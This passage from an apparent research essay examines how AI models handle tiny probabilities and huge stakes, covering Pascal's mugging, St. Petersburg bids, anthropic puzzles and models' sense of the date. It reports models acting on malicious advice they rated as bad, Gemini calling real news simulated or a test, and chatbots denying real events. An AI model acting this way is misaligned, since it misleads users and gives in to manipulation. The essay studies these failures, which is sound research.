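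Training on the Brier score would not help much either. If a model assigns zero probability to an event with a real chance of one in 1,000, its expected penalty is only 0.000001 higher than if it had given the real chance. Log loss, by contrast, puts no limit on the penalty for a wrong zero. A developer could therefore use a Brier reward to fix a model's ordinary overconfidence while barely discouraging dogmatic zeros.

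Calibration error averaged over many questions can also hide a single dogmatic belief. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 10,000 trivia questions but wrongly certain that the universe is finite. Adding that question to the test would raise the model's ECE by at most 0.0001. In practice, the model's answer couldn't be scored, because nobody knows whether the universe is finite.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it concerns calibration against the answers in the training text. Those answers are nearly always true for questions about capital cities, but for questions about the size of the universe or the nature of consciousness, they are only what people have written and may not be true.

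## Choice experiments with small probabilities and very large stakes

An AI with perfectly calibrated probabilities could still make ruinous choices if it had a bad rule for acting on them. The standard rule is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each of an action's possible outcomes by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the action with the highest total. This works well for insurance and ordinary bets, but it seems to go wrong in some cases, the best known of which is Pascal's mugging.

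### The mugger's offer

In the blog post that named the problem, *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. One arrow means exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. So 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and the number in the threat, which has four arrows, is far larger.

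Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal values happy days without limit and counts 2,000 of them as exactly twice as good as 1,000. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days, so Pascal's expected gain in days is

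10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake may have been to name a probability before he heard the promise. Earlier in the dialogue, he says the mugger is much less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100. If his probability always fell at least as fast as the promised reward grew, he could safely keep his wallet.

Yudkowsky's version shows why a standard prior does not behave this way. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the mugger's magic. The Solomonoff prior, which halves the probability for each bit, gives it a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A threat to 3↑↑3 people would be negligible, because that number has only 13 digits. But 3↑↑4 has about 3.6 trillion digits. Changing the 3 to a 4 adds a few bits at most, so the probability halves a few times while the payoff grows by a factor with trillions of digits.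 Short programs can describe numbers that grow faster than any penalty of this kind reduces their probability.

Even without a mugger, an agent with such a prior and no limit on its values can't calculate the expected value of an action. Ever less likely possibilities contribute ever larger amounts, so the total does not converge. The agent might spend its time typing random passwords in case one gave it access to a larger universe.

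The argument does not need magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. An AI that had learned only to dismiss claims of magic would have no defence against this argument.

### Answers and their costs

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability of any hypothesis in which one agent decides the fates of many others. Among N people, only a few can each decide what happens to all the rest, so the prior probability of being one of them is roughly 1/N. Multiplying this by N lives gives an expected value of about one life however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

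This leverage penalty does little harm at moderate stakes. An offer to save 10³⁰ lives would start with a probability of one in 10³⁰, and about 100 bits of evidence would bring it to even odds. But suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. Overcoming the penalty would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, but someone who took in a million bits a second for 80 years would receive only about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bits.

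The leverage penalty therefore fixes a problem in decision-making but creates one in the prior, which now contains a near-zero probability that no evidence the agent could receive would raise. An agent with this prior would also reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if the theory implied that people alive today could affect a googolplex of descendants. This is close to Bostrom's example of an AI that cannot believe in an infinite universe.

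Another answer is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. If no outcome can have a value above B, an offer with probability p is worth at most p × B. With Bostrom's numbers, Pascal would keep his wallet if his limit were below 10¹⁶ happy days. An agent with this limit can still believe that larger payoffs exist, which a prior probability of zero would rule out.

Bounded utility leads to choices that are hard to defend near the limit. Suppose the value of saving n lives is 1 − exp(−n/10 billion). Saving 100 billion lives then has a value of 0.99995, and saving a trillion has a value of almost exactly 1, so the agent would rather save 100 billion for certain than take a 99.99 percent chance of saving a trillion. The theory also does not specify where the limit should be, and a high enough limit makes the agent vulnerable to the mugger again.

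Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, look for an answer that leaves standard decision theory intact. In their continuation of the dialogue, Pascal refuses to give one probability for every promise. He says instead that the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

This probability multiplied by x is always less than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently promise the same. If each colleague is as likely to deliver as he is, a promise of 50 days has an expected value of more than 50 million days. Pascal gives the story about the colleagues one chance in 10¹⁸, but a promise of 100 days is still worth more than 100,000 days. Pascal could avoid this result by making his probabilities fall faster, but he admits that his only reason for doing so is to avoid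 paying.

Hiller and Hasan adapt an old objection to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that there are many possible gods, and some might reward the opposite behaviour. Similarly, there may be many possible muggers. An agent can discount a tiny chance of a great reward that someone has pointed out if refusing might lead to many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. For example, some other magician might reward people who keep their wallets.

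This avoids both a dogmatic prior and a limit on value, but it depends on the possible rewards balancing. Yudkowsky had already argued that if they did not cancel exactly, the remaining difference would dominate an AI's decision. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, an imbalance of one part in a googolplex would be more than enough. The offer probably creates an imbalance, since people do what they promise more often than the reverse. People can treat a rough balance as exact and refuse the offer, but a machine that calculates everything would need a reason to do the same.

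Human text contains the mugging and all these answers. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his idea of rationality than pay, but that he could not state the principle behind his refusal. A language model has probably learned that nearly everyone refuses. It has also learned the argument for paying, and predicting both kinds of text equally well does not determine which one will guide its actions. Fiction complicates this further, because strangers in stories who offer magic for little in return often deliver it, as when Jack trades a cow for beans that grow into a beanstalk.

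### The St. Petersburg game

No published experiment appears to have offered current language models a Pascalian mugging and measured how often they pay. The nearest is a test with the St. Petersburg game, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. In this game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The expected prize is

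Σ (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit, yet people will typically pay only a few dollars to play.

In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli's explanation was that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If the value of a prize is the logarithm of its dollar amount, the average value of the game is Σ n ln 2/2ⁿ, or ln 4, which makes it worth $4 to a player with no other money. However, the logarithm has no upper limit either. A game that paid e to the power of 2ⁿ dollars would again have infinite value, so an agent that valued money this way would still be vulnerable to a mugger who made large enough promises.

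Huang and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. They ran each prompt 10 times at a temperature of 0, where a model picks its most likely token at each step, and 30 times at 0.7, where its answers vary more. They took each model's median bid. At temperature 0, 25 models gave a finite bid, and the median was $20. At 0.7, 26 did, and the median was $10.

These bids look like human caution, so the researchers changed the game to test whether the models would still behave like people. They classed a response as "computationally rational" if it went straight to a limit set by the arithmetic.

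| Version of the game | Response that follows the arithmetic | Models, temperature 0 | Models, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Infinite bid | 3 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| At most 20 tosses | $21 | 25 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| 100 plays with $10,000 in total | $100 per play | 15 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Player has $100 or $10,000 | Nearly all the money | 13 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

In the 20-toss version, the first 20 terms of the sum contribute $1 each. If all 20 tosses land tails, the player wins $1,048,576, and the chance of this is one in 1,048,576, which adds another dollar and brings the total to $21. Of this, $11 comes from prizes of $2,048 or more, which have a combined probability of one in 1,024. A model that bids $21 is therefore valuing small chances of large prizes at their full expected value.

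The two sets of bids also conflict. For any sequence of tosses, the 20-toss game pays the same as the original or less, so it cannot be worth more to anyone who prefers more money. Yet at temperature 0.7, at least 11 models must have bid $10 or less for the original and $21 or more for the shorter game. No single attitude to risk could explain both bids. A likely explanation is that the models gave a familiar answer to a famous puzzle but calculated the expected value when the puzzle changed. If so, a model might refuse the mugger from the philosophy papers but pay someone who makes the same kind of offer worded as a business plan.

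More reassuringly, when Huang and colleagues told the models to calculate the expected value before bidding, 23 of the 28 still gave finite bids for the original game. Its expected value is infinite, so these models did not simply bid the expected value.

The models responded less to information about the player. The researchers cast the player as a farm worker who sorts produce, a registered nurse or a computer systems manager, jobs with average pay in Washington ranging from about $37,000 to $235,000. Only four models at temperature 0 and six at 0.7 raised their bids steadily with income. Telling the models to imagine being human increased the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 of 112 at temperature 0, but 73 patterns did not change.

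The study compared three Qwen base models with their instruction-tuned versions to see what post-training contributes. Instruction tuning changed the models' bids more often than it changed how they responded to a new version of the game. At temperature 0, it lowered 25 of 48 bids and raised 5, but left 30 of 42 response patterns unchanged. At temperature 0.7, it lowered 20 bids and raised 10, and left 31 patterns unchanged.

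The study has several limits. The models had to answer with only a number, and all except o3 and Grok-4 ran with reasoning mode off. The researchers dropped models that could not calculate the game's expected value, which probably favoured models that follow the arithmetic. They also took their idea of a human-like response from earlier research instead of giving people the same prompts. The game also lacks a central feature of the mugging, which is uncertainty about the odds and about whether the prize exists.

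### Reasoning models and expected value

Switching on reasoning may bring models closer to maximising expected payoff, the rule that leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in Pascal's mugging. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between pairs of gambles. Among the leading models, the choices of those trained to reason correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximiser of expected payoff. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people, though the gambles were of a kind known to bring out human departures from the rule. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference between models.

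Older models had been moving the other way. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers about probabilities but more human-like answers about preferences. Claude 2 matched the typical human choice on one of six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus on four. The study suggests training on human feedback may be part of the reason. If so, post-training can push a model's attitude to risk in either direction, depending on what it rewards.

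Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Every leading model's choices then moved further from expected value, though those of the reasoning models moved less. A prize with a one-in-a-million chance would almost never appear in a list of 100 payoffs, so an agent that learned from such a list would ignore it. But muggings always come as descriptions, and an agent that read a description of the same prize could multiply its probability by any payoff described.

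Most models do show some caution. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that six of the seven models in its main comparison preferred a sure amount to a gamble of equal expected value. GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99 percent of trials when the gamble's expected value was higher, 28 percent when the two were equal and 3 percent when it was lower. This kind of caution decides between options of equal value, but it gives little protection against an offer whose calculated value is a hundred, or a googol, times its price.

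The effect of the stakes is easiest to see in the probability at which a bet becomes worth taking. If a bet costs C when it fails and gains G when it succeeds, a maximiser of expected value accepts when

p > C / (C + G)

One instruction in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* makes missing an event twice as bad as a false alarm, so the model should act when the probability of the event is above one third. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal loses 1 unit of utility if he hands over his wallet and gains about 10¹⁸ if the mugger keeps his promise, so the threshold is about 10⁻¹⁸. The probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise is 100 times higher.

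In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model a series of nine coding contracts. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so accepting it was worthwhile on average only if the chance of success was above one half. The tasks were chosen so that the model could solve about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned from their failures to turn down more contracts and earned more as a result.

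A model that acts consistently on its stated probabilities is only as safe as those probabilities. When the stakes are a dollar, overestimating a chance by 10 percentage points changes the model's choice only near the threshold. With Pascal's mugger, the difference between one in a million and one in 10²⁰ can decide whether the model pays, and no calibration test can show whether it has estimated such a small probability correctly. People often use "one in a million" for anything very unlikely, and a model that gives this estimate for the same reason would pay the mugger.

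Models may also distort the probabilities they are given. People usually give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why they buy lottery tickets. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models bet on whether a coin was in a red or a blue box, with the ratio of one color to the other ranging from 6:4 to 9:1. They acted as if likely outcomes were more likely, and unlikely ones less likely, than they really were, and this distortion was stronger than in people.

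Underweighting small probabilities would not be enough to protect a model from muggers. If a model squared the odds, treating 1 to 9 as 1 to 81, it would treat Pascal's one chance in 10¹⁶ as one in 10³² and refuse 10¹⁸ happy days. The mugger would only have to promise 10³⁴ instead. The experiment also tested no probability below 10 percent, so it gives no direct evidence about how models treat one chance in a million.

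### Persuasion by argument and advice

A mugger also makes arguments, and arguments can change a model's choices. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), one model tried to talk another out of its choice in a moral dilemma. The two most easily persuaded models changed their choices in almost half of the scenarios, while others mostly kept theirs. These models are now old, and the dilemmas did not involve astronomical stakes.

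More recently, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in *Under the Influence* (2026). The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal among online listings that included a scam, and choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model gave advice at every step, and in some runs it secretly tried to mislead them. Without advice, each model solved 67 to 74 percent of the tasks on average. Malicious advice lowered this by an average of 41 percentage points.

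The models could tell that the advice was bad. They rated the recommended action from −1 to 1 before seeing its result, and the ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from misplaced trust. With only 24 tasks, the exact figures could easily change, but all six models showed the gap between judging and acting.

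This gap makes it risky to judge an AI's resistance to muggers by asking for its opinion. A model could explain what is wrong with Pascal's reasoning and still follow similar reasoning from an adviser halfway through a task. Nobody seems to have tested whether larger stakes make such advice more persuasive to current models. A researcher could disguise the puzzle, keep the price fixed, raise the promised benefit from a thousand lives to 3↑↑↑3, and record how often the model pays. If the model paid more often as the number rose, while its stated probability stayed the same, it would be vulnerable to the mugging.

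### Restricted rationality and written limits

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested an interim decision theory that would make an AI ignore esoteric considerations, even some that might turn out to be sound. The AI would use this theory until certain conditions held, then switch to whatever theory its makers would choose after long reflection.

No developer has built this, but some have written limits for their models that serve part of the same purpose. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should stay firm when it encounters a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one of these lines, even if it came up with the argument itself. It may admit that it finds the argument interesting and can't immediately answer it.

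The constraints forbid actions and do not set goals. Claude must not help build such a weapon, but the constraint does not require it to stop everyone else from building one. Refusing therefore always satisfies every constraint, and no promised payoff affects the decision. Claude should refuse a mugger who says that a small attack today will save 3↑↑↑3 lives, just as it should refuse one who offers five dollars.

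However, most muggings would not cross any of these lines. Handing over a wallet or spending a company's research budget on a hopeless project breaks no hard constraint. Under the constitution, Claude should use judgement in such cases, keeping a strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways and treating a conclusion that conflicts badly with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This is closer to Bostrom's interim theory, because it lets Claude explore a strange argument without acting on it.

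OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) puts more weight on whose wishes count. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. It treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people want. Under this approach, a stranger's offer on a web page has no authority over an assistant working for someone else. The protection is weaker when the user is persuaded by the mugger's argument and tells the assistant to pay. The assistant could still object, since harm minimisation, honesty and care are also among the document's values.

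Written limits help only if training makes a model follow them in situations that nobody anticipated. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports some encouraging evidence from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

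These results suggest that teaching a model reasons generalises better than training it on examples. A developer who trained a model on a thousand muggings might teach it only to recognise muggings. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can hold, because a method can work unusually well in one set of tests without working everywhere. Neither finding concerned tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, so it is unknown whether a model trained on such documents would resist a new version of the mugging.

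### True warnings

Any defence against muggers may also block true warnings. The method that Robinson and colleagues developed to protect their models has this drawback. In three separate queries, the model extracts the action that the adviser recommends, rates that action without seeing the adviser's words, and chooses an action without any advice. A program then uses Bayes' rule to decide how far to trust the adviser. This method raised performance by 36 percentage points under malicious advice but lowered it by 17 points under helpful advice. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative raised performance by 18 points under malicious advice and lowered it by 16 points under helpful advice.

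With rare disasters, the losses can be much larger. Suppose an AI ignores every probability below one in a million and runs a million factories, each with a one in two million chance of a fatal leak in a given year. It would ignore the danger at each factory, although the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39 percent. The rule's results also depend on how a risk is divided up. The AI would act on a one in 100,000 chance of a fire, but it would ignore the same risk if an engineer listed it as 20 separate causes, each with a one in two million chance.

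People routinely guard against risks of around one in a million, as when they wear a seatbelt on a short drive, and nobody calls this a Pascal's mugging. The size of the disaster does not make an appeal suspicious. As *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues in the case of AI safety, the relevant probability is the chance that one's own action improves the outcome, not the chance of the disaster. Even if a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, people have no reason to pay for a precaution that would do nothing to prevent it, but a cheap precaution that works may be justified against a much less likely catastrophe.

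An AI can also check a warning before acting on it. If a warning has one chance in 10,000 of being true, and acting on it would prevent a loss of $100 million, then acting on it has an expected value of $10,000, which justifies a $100 inspection. An honest engineer can usually point to something worth inspecting, such as a corroded valve, while a mugger from another dimension usually can't. Even if the mugger could, an AI with a leverage penalty could not learn much from the inspection.

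## Evidence on how models judge where and when they are

An AI could weigh every promise and warning correctly and still be mistaken about its own situation. Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Bostrom mentioned them only in a parenthesis in 2014, but they matter constantly for language models, which have to answer people without knowing the date, and often without knowing whether the person is a customer or a researcher running a test.

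### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known puzzle about such beliefs is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

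Armstrong (2017) sets out the two main rules in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under the self-sampling assumption, Beauty keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world, then reasons as if she were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist in it. She knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new by waking, and the probability of heads stays at one half. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were chosen at random from all the observers who might exist, which favours worlds with more observers. Only one of the three equally likely awakenings follows heads, so the probability of heads is one third.

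| Beauty's probability | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, on waking | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, on waking | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Both rules have an awkward consequence. The "thirder" changes her mind about a fair coin although she has apparently learned nothing. The "halfer" becomes two-thirds confident of heads once she learns that it is Monday. Since the experimenters wake her on Monday in any case, they could wait until that night to toss the coin, and she would be two-thirds confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. "Double halfers" stay at one half before and after learning that it is Monday, but they must give up the standard rule for updating.

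Self-sampling also needs a reference class, the set of observers one might have been. Beauty's own awakenings can serve as the class in her case, but for larger questions it is unclear whether the class should include only humans or also animals and machines.

### The doomsday argument

The choice of rule has a startling effect on beliefs about human extinction. Suppose that the number of humans who will ever be born is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that both totals start with a probability of one half. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so someone alive today is roughly the 100-billionth human. Under self-sampling, a person is equally likely to have any place in the order of births, so the chance of having this exact place is 1/N if there are N people in all. Bayes' rule then gives the smaller total a probability of

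(1/2 × 1/200 billion) / (1/2 × 1/200 billion + 1/2 × 1/200 trillion) = 1/1.001 ≈ 0.999

Someone who thought humanity had an even chance of a very long future is now almost certain that it will not have one, without having learned anything about wars, diseases or asteroids.

Self-indication cancels the shift. A world with 200 trillion people contains a thousand times as many observers as one with 200 billion, so existing at all favours the larger world by a thousand to one. Being the 100-billionth human favours the smaller world by the same factor, so the probability returns to one half.

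But self-indication has its own problem, which Bostrom illustrated with the example of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the philosopher's own existence already makes the larger universe a trillion times as likely as the smaller one. If the experiment then favours the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher still gives odds of a million to one on the larger.

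Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, calls such results apparently absurd and defends a third approach. Under this approach, an observer should take into account everything she knows, including her exact memories, but express it without words like "I" and "now". She then asks how likely it is, under each theory, that someone with those memories exists. In practice, this usually gives the same answers as self-indication.

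A faulty rule for self-location can therefore do as much damage as a faulty prior over worlds. Bostrom's first example of a bad prior gave zero probability to an infinite universe. Self-indication, taken literally, leads to the opposite error. It weights each possible universe by its number of observers, so if an infinite universe with infinitely many observers starts with any positive probability, it becomes certain and every finite universe gets zero probability.

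### Bets and decisions

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes an attempt by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock to settle the dispute by seeing who loses money. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $20 on heads. A halfer considers each price fair, but she loses $5 however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she spends $25 and gets back $20. If it lands tails, she buys the $10 ticket twice, so she spends $35 and gets back $30.

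A halfer can avoid the loss by following evidential decision theory, which treats her choice as evidence of what she does on the other day. She then expects to lose $20 on the $10 tickets if the coin landed tails and to gain only $10 if it landed heads, so she refuses them. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, does not give her this reason to refuse. In the standard puzzle, evidential halfers and causal thirders place the same bets. Conitzer constructed a version with coloured rooms in which evidential reasoners are certain to lose money, whether they are halfers or thirders.

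So a bet tests a belief and a decision rule together, as a language model's choices do.

Armstrong proposes to settle the decision and leave the probability alone. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can pay x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She is in the same position each time, so she will make the same choice each time. If she cares about her total winnings, she should buy when

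1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2 × (1 − x) > 0

which holds for any price below 67 cents. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, the factor of 2 disappears and she should pay no more than 50 cents. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but both have used only the ordinary probability of a coin toss. What separates them is how much they care about their other awakenings.

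Armstrong uses the same method to remove the extra risk of extinction from the doomsday argument. But this moves the difficulty from beliefs to values, because an AI that runs as many copies would need an attitude towards those copies' interests. Its developers may never have thought about which attitude it has.

### What models answer

A model cannot learn the accepted rule from human text, because there isn't one. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 28 percent of those who answered the Sleeping Beauty question favoured one third and 19 percent favoured one half. More than half gave some other response.

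Language models seem to agree with one another much more. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal test from early 2026 of seven leading models from American and Chinese developers, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven answered one third to the Sleeping Beauty problem. The tester asked for each model's "personal" answer and did not run the prompt thousands of times. The models' stated confidence varied with small changes in wording. Claude sometimes took the double halfer position, with 55 percent confidence, after reading a series of posts that argued for it.

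The models in the test may agree on one third because it is more common in online writing about decision theory, because human raters prefer it, or because it is correct. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports a similar pattern on other questions. The philosopher David Freeborn gave a range of models the same 2020 survey, and they often agreed where philosophers are divided. Their answers leaned towards views popular among Bayesian rationalists and effective altruists. Freeborn cautions against calling these answers beliefs, because a model may be playing a role and may change its answer under pressure.

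A model that gives the thirder's answer might not bet as a sensible thirder would. All seven models also chose one box in Newcomb's problem, as evidential decision theory recommends. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a second box containing $1,000. But a Beauty who combines a probability of one third for heads with evidential reasoning counts her second awakening twice, once in her probabilities and once in her winnings. She would pay up to 80 cents for the ticket on tails, and would lose money on average at any price above 67 cents. The models may not make this mistake, since their answers to another puzzle didn't follow the simplest form of evidential decision theory, but nobody seems to have tested this by offering them the tickets.

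No published study appears to have measured how models respond to the doomsday argument either, or to the argument that observers like us probably live in a computer simulation. The only direct evidence on models' anthropic reasoning is therefore a few answers to one puzzle. Models also gave human-looking answers to the St. Petersburg game, but followed the arithmetic when researchers changed the rules.

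### Many copies of one model

A language model is in a position similar to Sleeping Beauty's, but the people who wrote about her never were. Thousands of copies of a model run at once, a copy usually has no memory of the other conversations, and some of the conversations are tests.

Suppose a copy receives a request that one real user is certain to send. There is an even chance that the developer has also run the identical request 1,000 times as a test. Under self-sampling, the probability that this copy is in a test is

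1/2 × 1,000/1,001 ≈ 50 percent

Under self-indication, the probability that the copy is in a test is 1,000/1,002, or 99.8 percent, because the world with the tests contains 1,001 copies and the world without them contains only one. The two rules would agree if the copy knew how many tests the developer had run. Since it does not, it should put that probability near 50 percent or near 100 percent, depending on which side is right in the dispute about Beauty's coin.

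The people who wrote a model's training text didn't have to work out where or when they were. A model that reasons exactly as they did could still wrongly assume that it shares their place and time.

### Estimating the date

The date is the simplest case, because a model's training data end some time before anyone uses the model. Suppose the data end in December 2024, the developer is equally likely to release the model at any time from 6 to 12 months later, and people use it evenly over the following year. The average conversation then takes place 9 + 6 = 15 months after the data end, in about March 2026. A given conversation has a 25 percent chance of taking place in 2025, a 75 percent chance of taking place in 2026, and no chance of taking place in 2024.

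This estimate treats the present conversation as a random draw from all the conversations the model has while it is in use, which is self-sampling on a small scale. A clock or a dated message should override the estimate.

Models do not seem to make this kind of correction by default. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether they expected a past-tense verb or a present or future one. The year at which the tense switches is the model's implied current year. For 13 base models, it fell an average of ten months from the end of the training data. It was too early for eight models and too late for only one. The estimates tend to be early probably because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training data contains relatively little about the last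 months before the cutoff.

The study also asked models directly for the current year. A base version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters answered 2016 on average, with about 6 percent confidence, though its training data ran to 2023. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time, with about 52 percent confidence. Post-training had taught the model to give the year its data ended, which is still not the year when people would be using it.

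Telling a model the date only partly solves the problem. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year in the prompt, the year the model stated changed to match in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by its grammar changed in only 1.7 percent. Fine-tuning on text with altered years moved the implied year to the target in one of eight models. A model can therefore state one current year but continue sentences as if it were another, and a developer who checked only the stated year would think the correction had worked.

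### Models that reject the date

In November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade it that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and at first had no internet connection. It accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

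An earlier model had made a similar error. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported in April 2025 that the model had noticed dates from 2025 and attributed them to a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, it apologised, but then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

Gemini 3's change of mind shows that it had not given 2025 a probability of zero. But internet access did not end its problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's record from February 2026, quotes the model's reasoning about news it had just found. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model first suspected that the search results were satire or came from an alternate reality, then gave the right name. When asked about a television appearance by the vice president, it decided that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled information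 about the future. It took the correct date in its prompt as further support for this theory.

A hypothesis like this can survive any amount of evidence even if the prior is not dogmatic. Suppose the model starts with odds of nine to one that somebody invented the 2026 news. If invented news would look exactly like real news, each new headline is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the odds stay at nine to one after a thousand headlines. To move the odds, the model has to notice that the two hypotheses do not predict quite the same thing. Thousands of detailed and consistent pages would be very laborious to fake, so they are more likely to exist if the events happened.

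Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually, by treating the present as a scenario and working within it. The problem was mostly wasted effort. A reader of the post suggested telling models during training that their knowledge would one day be months out of date and that search results would then contain unexpected information.

Other systems have denied events outright. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked the free default versions of several chatbots the same question about it, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." The search service Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Google's chatbot got it right, as Marcus notes in *Why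 ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

A model without a search tool had no way to get information about the raid, so a low probability would have been reasonable. The mistake was to treat the end of its training data as the present. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening in any month, the chance that it has happened within 15 months is about 14 percent. A model that leaves out the 15 months since its data ended will answer as if the chance were close to zero.

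These cases show that widely used systems make this error and were still making it in 2026. They do not show how often it occurs, because people share failures that amuse or alarm them and seldom post correct answers about the date. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count for the models of late 2026. The causes are also uncertain. Old training data must contribute, but Claude's training data also had a cutoff. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether training Gemini to resist malicious instructions had made it suspicious of surprising text in general.

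### Recognising tests

Gemini's suspicion that it was in a test is an example of evaluation awareness. This is a self-locating belief because it concerns which of many similar conversations the model is in. Unlike Beauty, a model often has useful clues about which one it is in.

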